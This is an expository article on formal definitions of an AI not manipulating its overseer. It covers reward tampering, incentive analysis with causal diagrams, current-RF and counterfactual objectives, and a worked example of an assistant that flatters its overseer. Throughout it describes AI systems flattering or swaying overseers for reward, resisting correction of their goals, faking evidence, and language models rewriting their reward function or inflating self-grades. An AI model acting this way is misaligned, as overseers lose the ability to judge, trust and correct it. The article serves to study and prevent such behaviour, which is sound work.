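# Formal definitions of not manipulating the overseer, and whether any can be trained

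## The overseer as something the AI can influence

AI systems learn much of what they do from people's judgments. A rater picks the better of two answers, a user clicks on a post or scrolls past it, an engineer corrects a mistake or stops a run, and training uses these signals to shape what the system does next. The overseer is the person or process that supplies the signals. Training this way works as long as the signals reflect the quality of the work. But the overseer is also part of the world the AI acts on, and people's beliefs, moods and standards change with what they read and hear. So an AI that maximizes approval can get more of it either by doing the task better or by changing the overseer into someone who approves more.

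Researchers call it tampering when a system changes the process that produces its feedback, including the person giving it, instead of doing the task. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) describe the problem as a gap between intended and observed reward. The intended reward is high when the AI has done what its designers had in mind, while the observed reward is the number the AI actually receives. A system that maximizes observed reward gains from anything that raises it, whatever happens to the intended reward. They judged that most systems at the time lacked the ability to tamper seriously. As a possible exception, they mentioned the computer scientist Stuart Russell's hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to collect more likes. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt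 and colleagues (2021) worried about systems that talk, since language is an effective way to sway human judgment. A chatbot's work is text that the overseer reads, and the same text can influence the overseer.

The requirement that an AI not manipulate its overseers is older than most of the mathematics for it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. Such a system must at least tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it and any new systems it builds. It also "must not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers", although they note that most goals one could give it would create incentives to do so. Suppose a system maximizes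 some quantity U and learns that its programmers meant it to maximize V. Being corrected would lead to less U, so the system has an incentive to mislead the programmers about the need for correction. They hope for a system that never has this incentive, rather than one that has it and cannot act on it.

The clause is in plain English, and making it more precise proved hard. In a toy model with a shutdown button, the paper describes a manipulative action as one that scores worse than some default action on the system's ordinary goal but makes the programmers less likely to press the button. The paper immediately acknowledges that this condition is neither necessary nor sufficient. For example, a system might take extra trouble to make a new subsystem corrigible, and programmers who see this might reasonably become less inclined to press the button. This action fits the description, but hardly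 anyone would call it manipulation.

### Effect, incentive and intention

Much depends on what "attempt" means. A formal definition can restrict the effect an AI has on its overseer, the AI's incentive to cause that effect, or the intention behind it, and an AI can satisfy one of these restrictions while violating another.

An effect is any change in the overseer that the AI's actions cause. Ruling out all effects is unworkable, because any useful answer changes the overseer who reads it.

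Whether an AI has an incentive to influence its overseer depends on both its objective and its environment. It has one if changing the overseer could change its score. Carey's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, uses separate terms for influence that earns the AI something (an instrumental control incentive) and influence that may also be a side effect (an impact incentive). Suppose a coding assistant's score comes only from an automatic test suite. Its curt replies may wear down the programmer who works with it, but it has no incentive to cause this because the programmer's mood never affects the score. Conversely, a system that learns from approval can from the start have an incentive to flatter, even if it never discovers flattery.

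Intention concerns the reasons behind a particular action. Kenton and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody knew how to express mathematically that an AI is trying to do something, and they described manipulative language in a way that doesn't require intent. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) has since defined intention formally, and intention shares its graphical conditions with incentives.

Most of the formal work restricts incentives because an analyst can work them out from the design alone, before any training and without looking inside the system. The analysis assumes that the system is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goal (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*). If a design leaves no incentive to influence the overseer, greater capability does not create one. But a weak or half-trained system may behave quite unlike the ideal maximizer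 in the analysis, and influence people for reasons the analysis does not cover.

### Rewards, policies and diagrams

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from reward. At each time step, the world is in some state and the AI takes an action. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and that action. A reward function (RF) assigns a number, the reward, to the situation. A policy is a rule for choosing actions given what the AI observes, and the standard agent follows the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

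*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models an AI that can change the person judging it, whereas the usual model has one fixed reward function. The person has a cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move the person from one state to another. In a toy example, the AI can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at −100, but once converted he rates each further exposure at +100. If the AI maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them, its best policy over any horizon longer than two steps is to influence him at every step, because the later ratings outweigh the first. The unconverted Bob would want the AI never to influence him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems that learn from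 engagement by reinforcement learning implicitly pursue the same objective, since every click comes from users as they are at that moment.

A causal influence diagram helps to locate such incentives. It is a graph of the AI's decisions, its objective and the variables between them, with arrows for causal influence. Arrows into a decision instead show what the AI knows when it decides. By convention, squares mark decisions, diamonds mark utilities (the quantities whose expected sum the AI maximizes) and circles mark everything else. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the graph from a model. The graph shows only which variables may depend on which others. A model adds the values each variable can take and the probability of each value given the variables with arrows into it.

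*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a recommender system as an example. In its diagram, the posts the system shows affect the user's clicks, which are the system's objective, both directly and by changing the user's opinions. The designers want the system to get clicks by matching posts to the user's interests. But it can also get them by influencing the user's opinions through posts that stir up strong emotions, if a more emotional user's clicks are easier to predict.

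### The instrumental control incentive

An AI has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if changing that variable through its decision could change how well it scores. An earlier notion lacked the condition "through its decision", so the AI had an incentive over anything it would gain from setting at will. Carey and colleagues point out that a chess program would then always have an incentive over its opponent's immediate resignation, even with no way to cause it.

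In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the corrected notion with a thought experiment in which the AI has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through the variable of interest, such as the user's opinions, and the other affects it through every other route. If the choice made with the first copy affects the score, the AI has an instrumental control incentive over the user's opinions.

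The formula in *Agent Incentives* says the same thing. Write X for the variable, U for total utility and c for what the AI knows when it decides. Let X(d) be the value X would take if the AI chose d. Let U(X(d)) be the utility that would follow if X took that value while the AI's actual decision went on acting through all other routes. The AI has an instrumental control incentive over X in context c if, for every optimal policy, there is a decision d with

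E[ U(X(d)) | c ] ≠ E[ U | c ].

For the recommender, the left side is the expected number of clicks on the post the system actually shows, from a user with the opinions some other post would have produced.

Checking this requires the full model, including its numbers. A simpler test uses only the graph and checks for a directed path from the decision through X to the objective. Without such a path, there is no incentive over X. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X takes the same value whatever the AI chooses, so X(d) equals X. If no path leads from X to the objective, then U stays the same whatever value X takes. In both cases, the two sides of the formula are equal. Everitt, Carey and their co-authors also prove that for every graph with such a path, some choice of numbers produces an incentive, so no sharper test is possible from the graph alone.

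A missing path proves that the incentive is absent, but a path proves only that the incentive exists for some choice of numbers. With other numbers, the objective may ignore X despite the arrow. Everitt, Hutter and their co-authors therefore use diagrams only to assert that an instrumental goal is absent. But *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) applies the term "instrumental control incentive" to any variable on such a path, so having one means only that an instrumental goal is possible.

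The test applies to manipulation when X is the overseer's judgment. Russell has suggested that an advanced AI would seek to manipulate its overseer to obtain reward, and *Agent Incentives* restates this as an instrumental control incentive over the overseer's behaviour. Ordinary training on feedback always contains the path, because the AI's output affects the overseer, whose judgment determines the reward. To rule out the incentive, designers have to change the objective or remove the path.

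The method has several limits. It requires knowing the causal structure, although part of that usually follows from how the designers built the system and its objective. The graph doesn't show how strong an incentive is. The definition also misses side effects. If nothing about the overseer affects the objective, it finds no incentive, even if every optimal policy changes the overseer in the same way. Finally, the method covers only a single decision by a single agent. Everitt, Fox and their co-authors give an example of how a diagram of one component can therefore mislead. In an actor-critic system, one component (the actor) chooses actions to get good scores from another (the critic), which learns to predict actual reward. The actor's objective is the critic's score for the action, so the actor's diagram has no path through the state of the world. Yet the actor behaves as if it were trying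 to control the state and collect reward, because the critic's scores have adapted to what brings reward.

### A running example

The following example comes from none of these papers. Its numbers are arbitrary and small enough to work through by hand.

An assistant can send its overseer one message before doing one piece of work. The overseer starts with a reward function at setting 1, which favours project 1. The assistant can send a true report about the two projects, which with probability 0.8 moves the overseer to setting 2, where project 2 earns more. Or it can flatter the overseer, which with probability 0.9 produces a lax setting that gives a reward of 10 whatever the assistant does. Setting 1 remains if the assistant stays silent or its message has no effect. The assistant then sees which setting is in force and chooses between the two projects and idling.

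| Work | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Lax setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project 1 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Project 2 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Idling | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Under setting 1 the best choice is project 1, and under setting 2 it is project 2. Under the lax setting all three pay the same, so the assistant has no reason to work, and it idles. The expected observed reward of each message is then:

- Silence: 5
- True report: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4
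- Flattery: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5

An assistant that maximizes observed reward flatters. Nine times out of ten the overseer gets no work out of it and is delighted.

We can apply the single-decision definition by treating the message as the decision and holding the later behaviour fixed, so that the assistant does whatever yields the most reward under the setting it finds. The diagram has a path from the message to the overseer's setting and from there to the reward, so an incentive is possible. The optimal message has an expected reward of 9.5, which drops to 5 if the setting it produces is replaced with the one silence would have left. The two sides of the formula differ, so the assistant has an instrumental control incentive over the overseer's setting. The size of the incentive, 4.5 points, can't be read from the diagram.

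If the assistant can't flatter, its best message is the true report, with a value of 7.4 compared with 5 for silence. It still has an incentive to influence the overseer's setting, so an assistant that can only tell the truth or stay silent fails this test just as the flatterer does. This is a serious problem for any proposal that removes the incentive entirely, because the overseer would presumably want the report.

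The table also doesn't show whether the report is honest. If the message were instead a clever lie that made project 2 look good, every probability and payoff could stay the same. Carroll and colleagues observe that Bob's story can likewise be changed to make the influence look desirable without changing the mathematics. Distinguishing manipulation from legitimate persuasion, the influence an overseer would want, therefore requires information that these numbers don't contain.

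### Three questions for every definition

Many proposals aim to remove the AI's gain from flattery. Everitt, Fox and their co-authors list several that remove instrumental control incentives, including judging the future by the current reward function and counting only the effects of an action that do not run through the user's opinions. These proposals can look equally good on paper, but three questions help to distinguish them.

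The example gives every probability needed to compute the definition, but nobody has those probabilities for a real person. Some definitions also need other information, such as what the overseer would have thought if the AI had never spoken. Kenton and colleagues raised this difficulty about three early remedies for feedback tampering. They judged that these remedies either required full Bayesian or counterfactual reasoning, which is hard to implement, or limited the user's ability to correct a faulty reward function.

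A definition that blocks flattery by blocking all influence also blocks the true report. The assistant goes back to silence and a score of 5, and the overseer never hears about project 2. To allow the report, a definition needs some way to tell it from flattery. Carroll and colleagues found the same trade-off when they compared eight notions of alignment for people whose preferences can change. Each notion either permitted undesirable influence or was too averse to risk, in some cases to the point where doing nothing was the only behaviour that counted as optimal.

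The theorems describe optimal policies, but a real system learns its policy by trial and error, from the feedback of people it may already be influencing, and it may never get close to the optimum. Much of the work on incentives doesn't address what happens in training. Carey's thesis, for instance, contains formal worked examples but no AI experiments. In the running example, a designer could adopt an objective that doesn't reward flattery and still end up with a flatterer, if the ratings that train the assistant come from an overseer who has already become lax.

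## Judging plans by the current reward function

In the running example, flattery raises the reward because it makes the overseer grade the work more leniently. One of the oldest remedies is to grade imagined future work by the standards the overseer holds now, before any message has been sent. Flattery then adds no reward, because the more lenient standards are never used.

The idea comes from work on self-rewriting programs. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a problem solver that replaces any part of its own code once it has proved that doing so has higher utility than leaving the code alone. It can even change its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. The machine would not swap a hard goal for a trivial one, because the swap would serve the old goal badly and so could not be proved better. However, in Schmidhuber's typical formulation,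 utility is the expected sum of reward inputs, and the rule protects the function that sums these inputs but not their source.

Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) criticized reinforcement learning for defining agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward, which is not what people want from them. Dewey's alternative, the observation-utility maximizer, uses its own utility function to evaluate its history of actions and observations. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant find it striking that an advanced reward maximizer resists every attempt to keep it from seizing its reward signal, while with observation-utility agents "the problem vanishes". But they warn that if the agent learns its utility function from people, it could be motivated to drug them to make its job easier.

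Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out how much depends on the details. Their example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface, through which it can set its own utility to 1 forever. They compare three agents:

- A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have by then. It uses the bug.
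- A "realistic" agent scores the future by its present function and foresees that its altered successor would play bad chess. It leaves the bug alone.
- An "ignorant" agent also uses its present function, but plans as if no modification could affect its later choices. It is indifferent to the bug and may damage itself by accident.

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. The 2016 theorem is stronger because it shows that every optimal policy of a realistic agent modifies itself only in harmless ways. Everitt, Filan and colleagues therefore favoured the realistic design, but noted that the agent will resist if its designers try to correct a mistake in its original utility function.

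That drawback matters more when a person keeps updating the reward function. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues studied this case in their work on reward tampering, first circulated in 2019 and revised in 2021. They called the general method current-RF optimization.

### One change to the objective

Let Sₜ be the state at time t and Θₜ the parameter that determines which reward function is in force then, so that the observed reward is R(Sₜ; Θₜ). A standard agent planning at time k maximizes the expected value of

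R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ).

A current-RF agent maximizes the expected value of

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ).

Only the parameter has changed. The agent would gain by altering Θₖ, but Θₖ is already fixed when it acts at time k. Later parameters no longer appear in the sum, so changing them can't raise the score directly.

Later changes to the reward function can still matter indirectly, because the agent replans at every step using the current function. It might spend several steps pushing rocks into a goal area, have its reward function corrected, and spend the next several steps pushing them out to make room for diamonds. Such behaviour is called time-inconsistent, and judging plans by the current reward function leaves open whether the agent should plan for it.

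A TI-considering agent predicts that its later actions will serve the later reward functions, and evaluates the results by the present one. It is the same as the "realistic" agent defined in 2016. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would choose all its later actions to serve the present function, although it won't. This method comes from research on agents that don't resist interruption.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to derive each agent's instrumental goals for its reward function. They assume first that the function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Second, it is state-based, meaning that the reward it assigns to a future situation depends on the situation and not on which function will then be in force. Third, it is uninformative, meaning that observing it doesn't help to predict the world. Under these assumptions,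 the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent can have for its reward function is to preserve it, or at least to ensure that any replacement leads to behaviour that is optimal by the old one. A TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence the function, and this result needs only the first two assumptions.

### Rocks and diamonds

A small grid shows the difference. The agent moves rocks and diamonds by walking into them, and at each step the reward is

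Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

Each parameter is either +1 or −1. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly gives rocks the higher reward. Two tiles in a far column represent the parameters, and stepping on one flips that parameter's sign. When the agent crosses the user's tile, the user corrects the function by setting diamonds to +1 and rocks to −1. The agent starts with a wall to its right and the user directly below, so it has to take a detour to avoid the user.

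An optimal standard agent sets both parameters to +1 and then collects rocks and diamonds. An optimal TI-considering agent avoids the parameter tiles and walks around the user, because a changed reward function would lead it to do something other than gather rocks. It gathers rocks for the rest of the episode. The TI-ignoring agent also sets out to gather rocks, but it has no reason to detour around the user. It crosses the user's tile, gets the correction, makes a new plan and gathers diamonds, as the user intended.

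This success depends partly on the layout. If the user stood one step off the shortest route, the TI-ignoring agent would have no reason to go there and would gather rocks. If a parameter tile lay on the route, the agent would walk over that too. The result rules out a motive to tamper, but an agent without that motive can still tamper by accident. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues therefore leave the choice between the two designs to the application, since it depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

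### The assistant and its three messages

The assistant in the running example starts at setting 1, so a current-RF assistant scores everything that follows by the first column of the payoff table, which gives 5 for project 1, 1 for project 2 and 0 for idling.

A TI-considering assistant also predicts what it will do later. If it stays silent, it will do project 1, which scores 5. If the true report succeeds, it will switch to project 2, which setting 1 scores at 1, so the report is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8. If flattery succeeds, it will idle, which scores 0, so flattery is worth 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. A TI-ignoring assistant assumes it will do project 1 whatever happens to the overseer, so every message scores 5.

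| Message | Standard agent | TI-considering | TI-ignoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| True report | 7.4 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Flattery | 9.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

Neither current-RF assistant has a reason to flatter, and neither has a reason to tell the overseer about project 2.

The TI-considering assistant stays silent to protect its goal, and with slightly different numbers the same motive leads it to manipulate the overseer. Suppose there is an even chance that the overseer will find the report elsewhere and move to setting 2. Silence is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3. A soothing message that keeps the overseer from looking further is worth 5, so the assistant sends it. By the definition in the previous section, it has an instrumental control incentive over the overseer's setting. Its aim is now to keep the overseer's standards fixed rather than to soften them. Soares and colleagues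 had this kind of agent in mind when they described a system that misleads its programmers about the need for correction.

The TI-ignoring assistant has no such incentive, but when its options tie, small differences in reward decide what it does. If writing any message loses a tenth of a point, the assistant stays silent and the overseer never learns about project 2. If a quicker way of working gains a tenth of a point and happens to flatter the overseer, the assistant adopts it. The overseer then becomes lax nine times in ten. When that happens, the lax setting becomes the current reward function, and the assistant idles and scores 10. Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved more generally that the indifference of their ignorant agents leaves them open to arbitrarily bad results.

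The method also uses the current standards however they came about. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob hates conspiracy theories until he is converted. A current-RF recommender will not convert him, because it scores its plans by his current ratings. But if a friend converts him, the recommender will start scoring its plans by his new ratings and show him conspiracy theories at every step.

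### When the reward function is a person

The three assumptions are plausible for a reward program running on a computer, but much less plausible when the reward function is someone's judgment.

Privacy is the hardest to satisfy. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues mention an agent that changes its reward function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate. Human overseers present a more ordinary difficulty, because their opinions also guide what they spend, whom they hire and what they check. Suppose a lax overseer stops watching the budget, and the extra money raises the value of project 1 from 5 to 7 by the standards of setting 1. The TI-ignoring assistant now values flattery at 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 5 = 6.8 and silence at 5, so it flatters, because a lax overseer helps it do project 1 well. (The TI-considering assistant still stays silent, because it expects to idle once the overseer is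 lax.) Current-RF optimization removes the incentive to seek more lenient judgment, but an agent can still have other reasons to influence people who control resources.

The state-based condition fails whenever the current reward function refers to later approval. For example, an agent that faithfully follows the current instruction to "keep the overseer satisfied" gains by making the overseer easy to satisfy, since satisfaction depends on the standards the overseer will have later. The drug in *Embedded Agency* can work the same way. If the agent's current task is to give people whatever they will want, changing what they want may be the easiest way to do it. So a designer has to write the current function in terms of the work, without mentioning how the overseer will feel about it, which is hard for many services.

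If the reward function carries information about the world, a TI-considering agent may tamper with it to see how the user reacts. For instance, an assistant could provoke its overseer to find out whether a budget cut is coming. The TI-ignoring agent avoids this problem because it plans as if it will never observe the later reward functions. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may hold only partly in many settings, and suggest judging the consequences case by case.

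Even when all three hold, an agent can falsify the evidence without changing the standards. In another version of the grid, the reward function's only input is the agent's camera image, and the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to the lens. It gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and visiting the goal area. With a human overseer, the equivalent is a false progress report. Current-RF optimization doesn't prevent this. Hibbard proposed computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world, because an agent that has taped up a picture can still correctly believe that no diamond is there. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues show that this can be combined with TI-ignoring planning, provided that the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly.

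### What an agent needs to compute it

A TI-ignoring agent needs to know little about people, because it doesn't have to forecast how the overseer will change. Its algorithm takes a model that predicts future states under each candidate policy, and a reward function that it can query about states that haven't happened. It then picks the policy whose predicted states score highest, without using the probabilities 0.8 and 0.9. The TI-considering algorithm does need those probabilities, because the best choice now depends on what the agent will choose afterwards. It has to predict later reward functions and work backwards from the final step.

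Both are difficult because of the queries they require. A person can't score a million imagined situations overnight, as a reward program can, and describing an imagined situation to someone may itself change their mind.

Many learning systems do not plan explicitly, and their learning algorithm may determine how they treat a changing objective. SARSA updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next, so the estimates reflect any change in later behaviour. Q-learning uses the action that looks best by its own estimates, regardless of what the agent does next. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) analysed what such algorithms learn when a supervisor overrides some of their actions. Some ignore the overrides entirely, while others try, to varying degrees, to avoid the ones that lower reward. On this basis, Everitt, Hutter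 and colleagues suggest that some variants of SARSA may be naturally TI-considering and Q-learning naturally TI-ignoring.

### Frozen reward models

A common way of training language models resembles current-RF optimization. Developers collect people's comparisons of answers, train a reward model to predict them, and hold that model fixed while the language model learns to score well on it. During this phase, the language model cannot change its reward by influencing people.

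In the running example, a frozen and accurate model of the overseer at setting 1 gives 0 for idling, however delighted the flattered overseer is. The trained assistant learns to do project 1 after any message, so all three messages score 5, as they do for the TI-ignoring assistant. But the TI-ignoring assistant adopts a new reward function as soon as it takes effect, whereas the frozen model doesn't reflect a change of mind until someone retrains it. If the overseer reads the report and moves to setting 2, the assistant keeps doing project 1. The report then leads to an expected 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6 points instead of 7.4, judged by the overseer's standards at the time.

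A frozen reward model is also only an estimate of someone's standards. If the raters liked being flattered when they gave their comparisons, the model has learned to give flattering text higher reward, and freezing it keeps that preference in place.

Developers don't freeze the reward model permanently. They collect new comparisons, often of the latest language model's own answers, and train a new reward model on them. The language model therefore can't affect the reward model within a round of training, but its answers can influence the next one. *Alignment Tampering*, from 2026, examines this loop. If a language model's biased answers are also better written, raters prefer them for their quality, but the comparisons don't record the reason. The new reward model then learns to favour the bias, and optimizing against it makes the bias stronger. In experiments, this happened with biases ranging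 from favoured keywords to brand promotion and sexist propaganda. Existing methods for making training more robust did not fully stop it without lowering the quality of the answers.

A planning agent consults its reward function explicitly, whereas a trained network has only the habits that reward has reinforced. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI with no chance to tamper with its rewards during training may later reason about where they came from, reinterpret them as the output of a particular mechanism, and behave very differently once it can take control of that mechanism. This is a conjecture about future systems, but freezing the reward model would not prevent such a change.

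### Few direct experiments

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues ended their analysis by calling for practical algorithms and tests. At least one direct attempt came five years later, in Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski's *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026). They wrote that no earlier work on the idea had evaluated it in practice. Their method wraps an ordinary learning algorithm and checks new experience before the agent learns from it. When an observed reward differs noticeably from what the agent's learned reward model predicts, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without, and scores both by the agent's current estimates of reward and value. If the copy trained on the new experience scores lower, the agent discards that experience.

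The tests covered seven tasks, including a version of rocks and diamonds in which a switch makes each rock appear to be worth +10. The ordinary learner exploited the false rewards. In every task, the wrapped learner performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, even though the wrapped learner never saw that reward. A variant of the check that compared the agent before and after a single training step did not reliably prevent cheating, because by the time the agent's behaviour shifted, its estimates already favoured the cheat.

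With this method, training on the simulated robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. The agent also needs initial experience free of cheating, which for the grid tasks came from versions with no opportunity to cheat. In one grid task, an agent without this experience did no better than the ordinary learner.

This agent is closer to the TI-considering design because it forecasts how it would change and judges the result by its present values. It should therefore share that design's faults. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated starting point can entrench bad preferences. Their version of rocks and diamonds has no user who corrects a mistaken reward function, so the results don't show whether the agent would accept a correction.

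The same experiments include the best available test of a frozen reward model. Opryshko and colleagues removed the check, froze the reward model after the initial phase and let the agent keep learning from it. In five of the seven tasks, including rocks and diamonds, this matched training on the true reward. It failed badly in a grid where crossing a certain cell reduces the observed reward only when a supervisor is present. A supervisor was always present in the initial phase, and the frozen model was inaccurate once the supervisor was sometimes absent. Nine of ten runs ended below the worst run trained on the true reward. In one run with a simulated four-legged robot, the agent exploited errors in the frozen model until the model predicted a score far above anything achievable, while the agent's real performance collapsed. Freezing the reward model may be enough for a simple task, but how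 well it works depends on the accuracy of the frozen model.

None of these seven tasks involves a person whose standards change. There is even less evidence for language models, because recent experiments mostly demonstrate the problem. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews work from 2024 in which models trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to. They did so less than 1% of the time and under artificial conditions, but further training against gaming did not eliminate the behavior. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models of up to 14 billion parameters on text versions of safety gridworlds, using the observed reward. This training widened the gap between the models' scores and what the designers wanted.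 Larger models, different prompts and finer credit for individual actions did not close the gap.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) comes closest to testing current-RF optimization. When a model's grade for its own work determined its reward, the model learned to inflate the grade. Cutting the link between grade and reward reduced the inflation, although the models could remain overconfident. That fits the reasoning behind current-RF optimization, since a judgment the model can change no longer affects its reward. But the experiment did not have a model score its plans by its current reward function. The paper also notes that a model aware of its situation might inflate its grades anyway, for example to influence whether its developers deploy it.

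## Asking what the overseer would have wanted without the AI

Current-RF optimization uses the overseer's present standards, even if flattery has already made them lax. The alternative is to grade by the standards the overseer would have held if the AI had instead followed some fixed, harmless policy.

### The counterfactual reward function

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues set out this objective alongside current-RF optimization. The designers choose a safe policy that should have little influence on the person. Write Θ′ₜ for the reward parameter that would have been in force at time t if the AI had followed the safe policy from the start. An agent planning at time k then maximizes the expected value of

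R(Sₖ₊₁; Θ′ₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θ′ₖ₊₂) + … + R(Sₘ; Θ′ₘ).

The agent's real actions determine the states, and only the parameter used to grade them comes from the imagined history. That parameter can change between time steps, so the agent can plan for the overseer to change their mind if that would have happened anyway. A current-RF agent can't, because it grades the whole future by a single parameter.

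The causal influence diagram for this objective is a twin network, in which most variables appear twice. One copy shows what follows from the agent's actual decisions, and the other shows what would have followed from the safe policy. Each reward has arrows from an actual state and a counterfactual reward function. No path leads from the agent's decisions to the counterfactual reward function, so the agent can't raise its score by changing what is rewarded.

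The agent may still have an incentive to make the actual reward function more informative about the counterfactual one. Both functions come from the same person, so the actual one is evidence about the counterfactual one. The agent observes the actual function and acts on what it learns, and those later actions affect its reward. If the reward function is private, state-based and uninformative about the world (the assumptions from the previous section), this is the only instrumental goal the agent can have for it. The incentive is often welcome because it leads the agent to ask about its task, but Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point out that it could also lead an agent to interrogate the user by force.

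In the grid with rocks and diamonds, suppose the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has already learned how the user makes corrections can predict that, under this policy, the user would have set the function to reward diamonds, so it gathers diamonds.

### Silence or the report as the safe policy

In the running example, the obvious safe policy is silence. The counterfactual setting is then always setting 1, so the assistant behaves like one trained on a frozen model of that setting. It does project 1 after any message, and every message scores 5. An overseer who has fallen for flattery still gets project 1, but so does an overseer who has read the report and now wants project 2 for good reasons. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues list this as a drawback of the method, since the agent may ignore a real update that the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy.

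Now suppose the safe policy is to send the true report. The counterfactual setting is setting 2 with probability 0.8 and setting 1 with probability 0.2. If the assistant actually sends the report, the overseer's reaction reveals which setting it is, and the assistant can pick the matching project, for an expected value of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4. If it stays silent, it has to guess, and its better guess is project 2, with an expected value of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.6. The assistant therefore has an incentive to inform the overseer, because it learns the counterfactual setting from the reaction.

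| Message | Safe policy is silence | Safe policy is the report |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 5 | 6.6 |
| True report | 5 | 7.4 |
| Flattery | 5 | 6.6 |

The 6.6 for flattery assumes that a person's reaction to flattery is unrelated to how they would have reacted to the report. Suppose instead that the one overseer in ten who resists flattery would always have resisted the report too. If flattery fails, the assistant then knows to do project 1, and if it succeeds, project 2 is still the better guess. The value of flattery rises to 0.8 × 8 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.0, which is more than the value of silence. If the report took half a point more effort to write than flattery, the assistant would flatter. So the incentive to gather information can lead to manipulation even though the assistant gains nothing from the overseer's laxness itself.

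The method favours the report in the right-hand column only because the designers wrote the report into the safe policy. It would favour a clever lie just as much if they had written that in instead. The designers decide what counts as legitimate persuasion when they choose the safe policy, so they have to decide it before the method can help. That is easy enough for one message, but an assistant that answers thousands of different questions needs a safe policy that already informs people well, which is most of what the designers were trying to build.

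### Estimating what never happened

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues give an algorithm for the calculation. For each candidate policy, the agent predicts a full sequence of states and reward functions. It uses Bayes' rule to infer the user's intentions from that sequence. It then replays the history from the start under the safe policy, with the same intentions, to find which reward functions the user would have put in place. It scores the predicted states with those reward functions. It has to repeat this many times to average out the randomness, which takes a lot of computation.

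The agent can learn to make such estimates if the user updates the reward function by the same process in the actual world and the imagined one. This assumption is reasonable for a program with an update button, but less so for a person who has talked to the assistant every day for a year, since the way they weigh evidence may have changed.

Even with a stable process, ordinary experiments don't supply everything the calculation needs. A trial that sends the report to some overseers and nothing to others would yield the figure of 0.8, but it would not show how a particular overseer who received flattery would have responded to the report. The two values for flattery above, 6.6 and 7.0, come from populations that respond identically to each message on its own, so a trial that sends each person only one message could not distinguish them.

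In case the counterfactual calculation goes wrong, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest making the agent TI-ignoring about the learning process itself. The agent then has no reason to resist if the user replaces the calculation with a rule that outputs the present reward function.

### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general treatment, covering agents that learn their reward function while already acting on it. It defines a learning process as a rule that takes a complete history of actions and observations and returns probabilities for the possible reward functions. It then defines two properties that such a process can have.

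A process is unriggable if, at every point in the history, the agent's choice of policy does not change the expected reward function. The expected reward function is the average of the reward functions the agent might end up with, weighted by their probabilities.

A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on which environment the agent is in. Formally, there must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) of each reward function R in each environment μ, such that after any history h

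P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over environments. The agent can then find out what its reward function is, but it can't change the answer. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.

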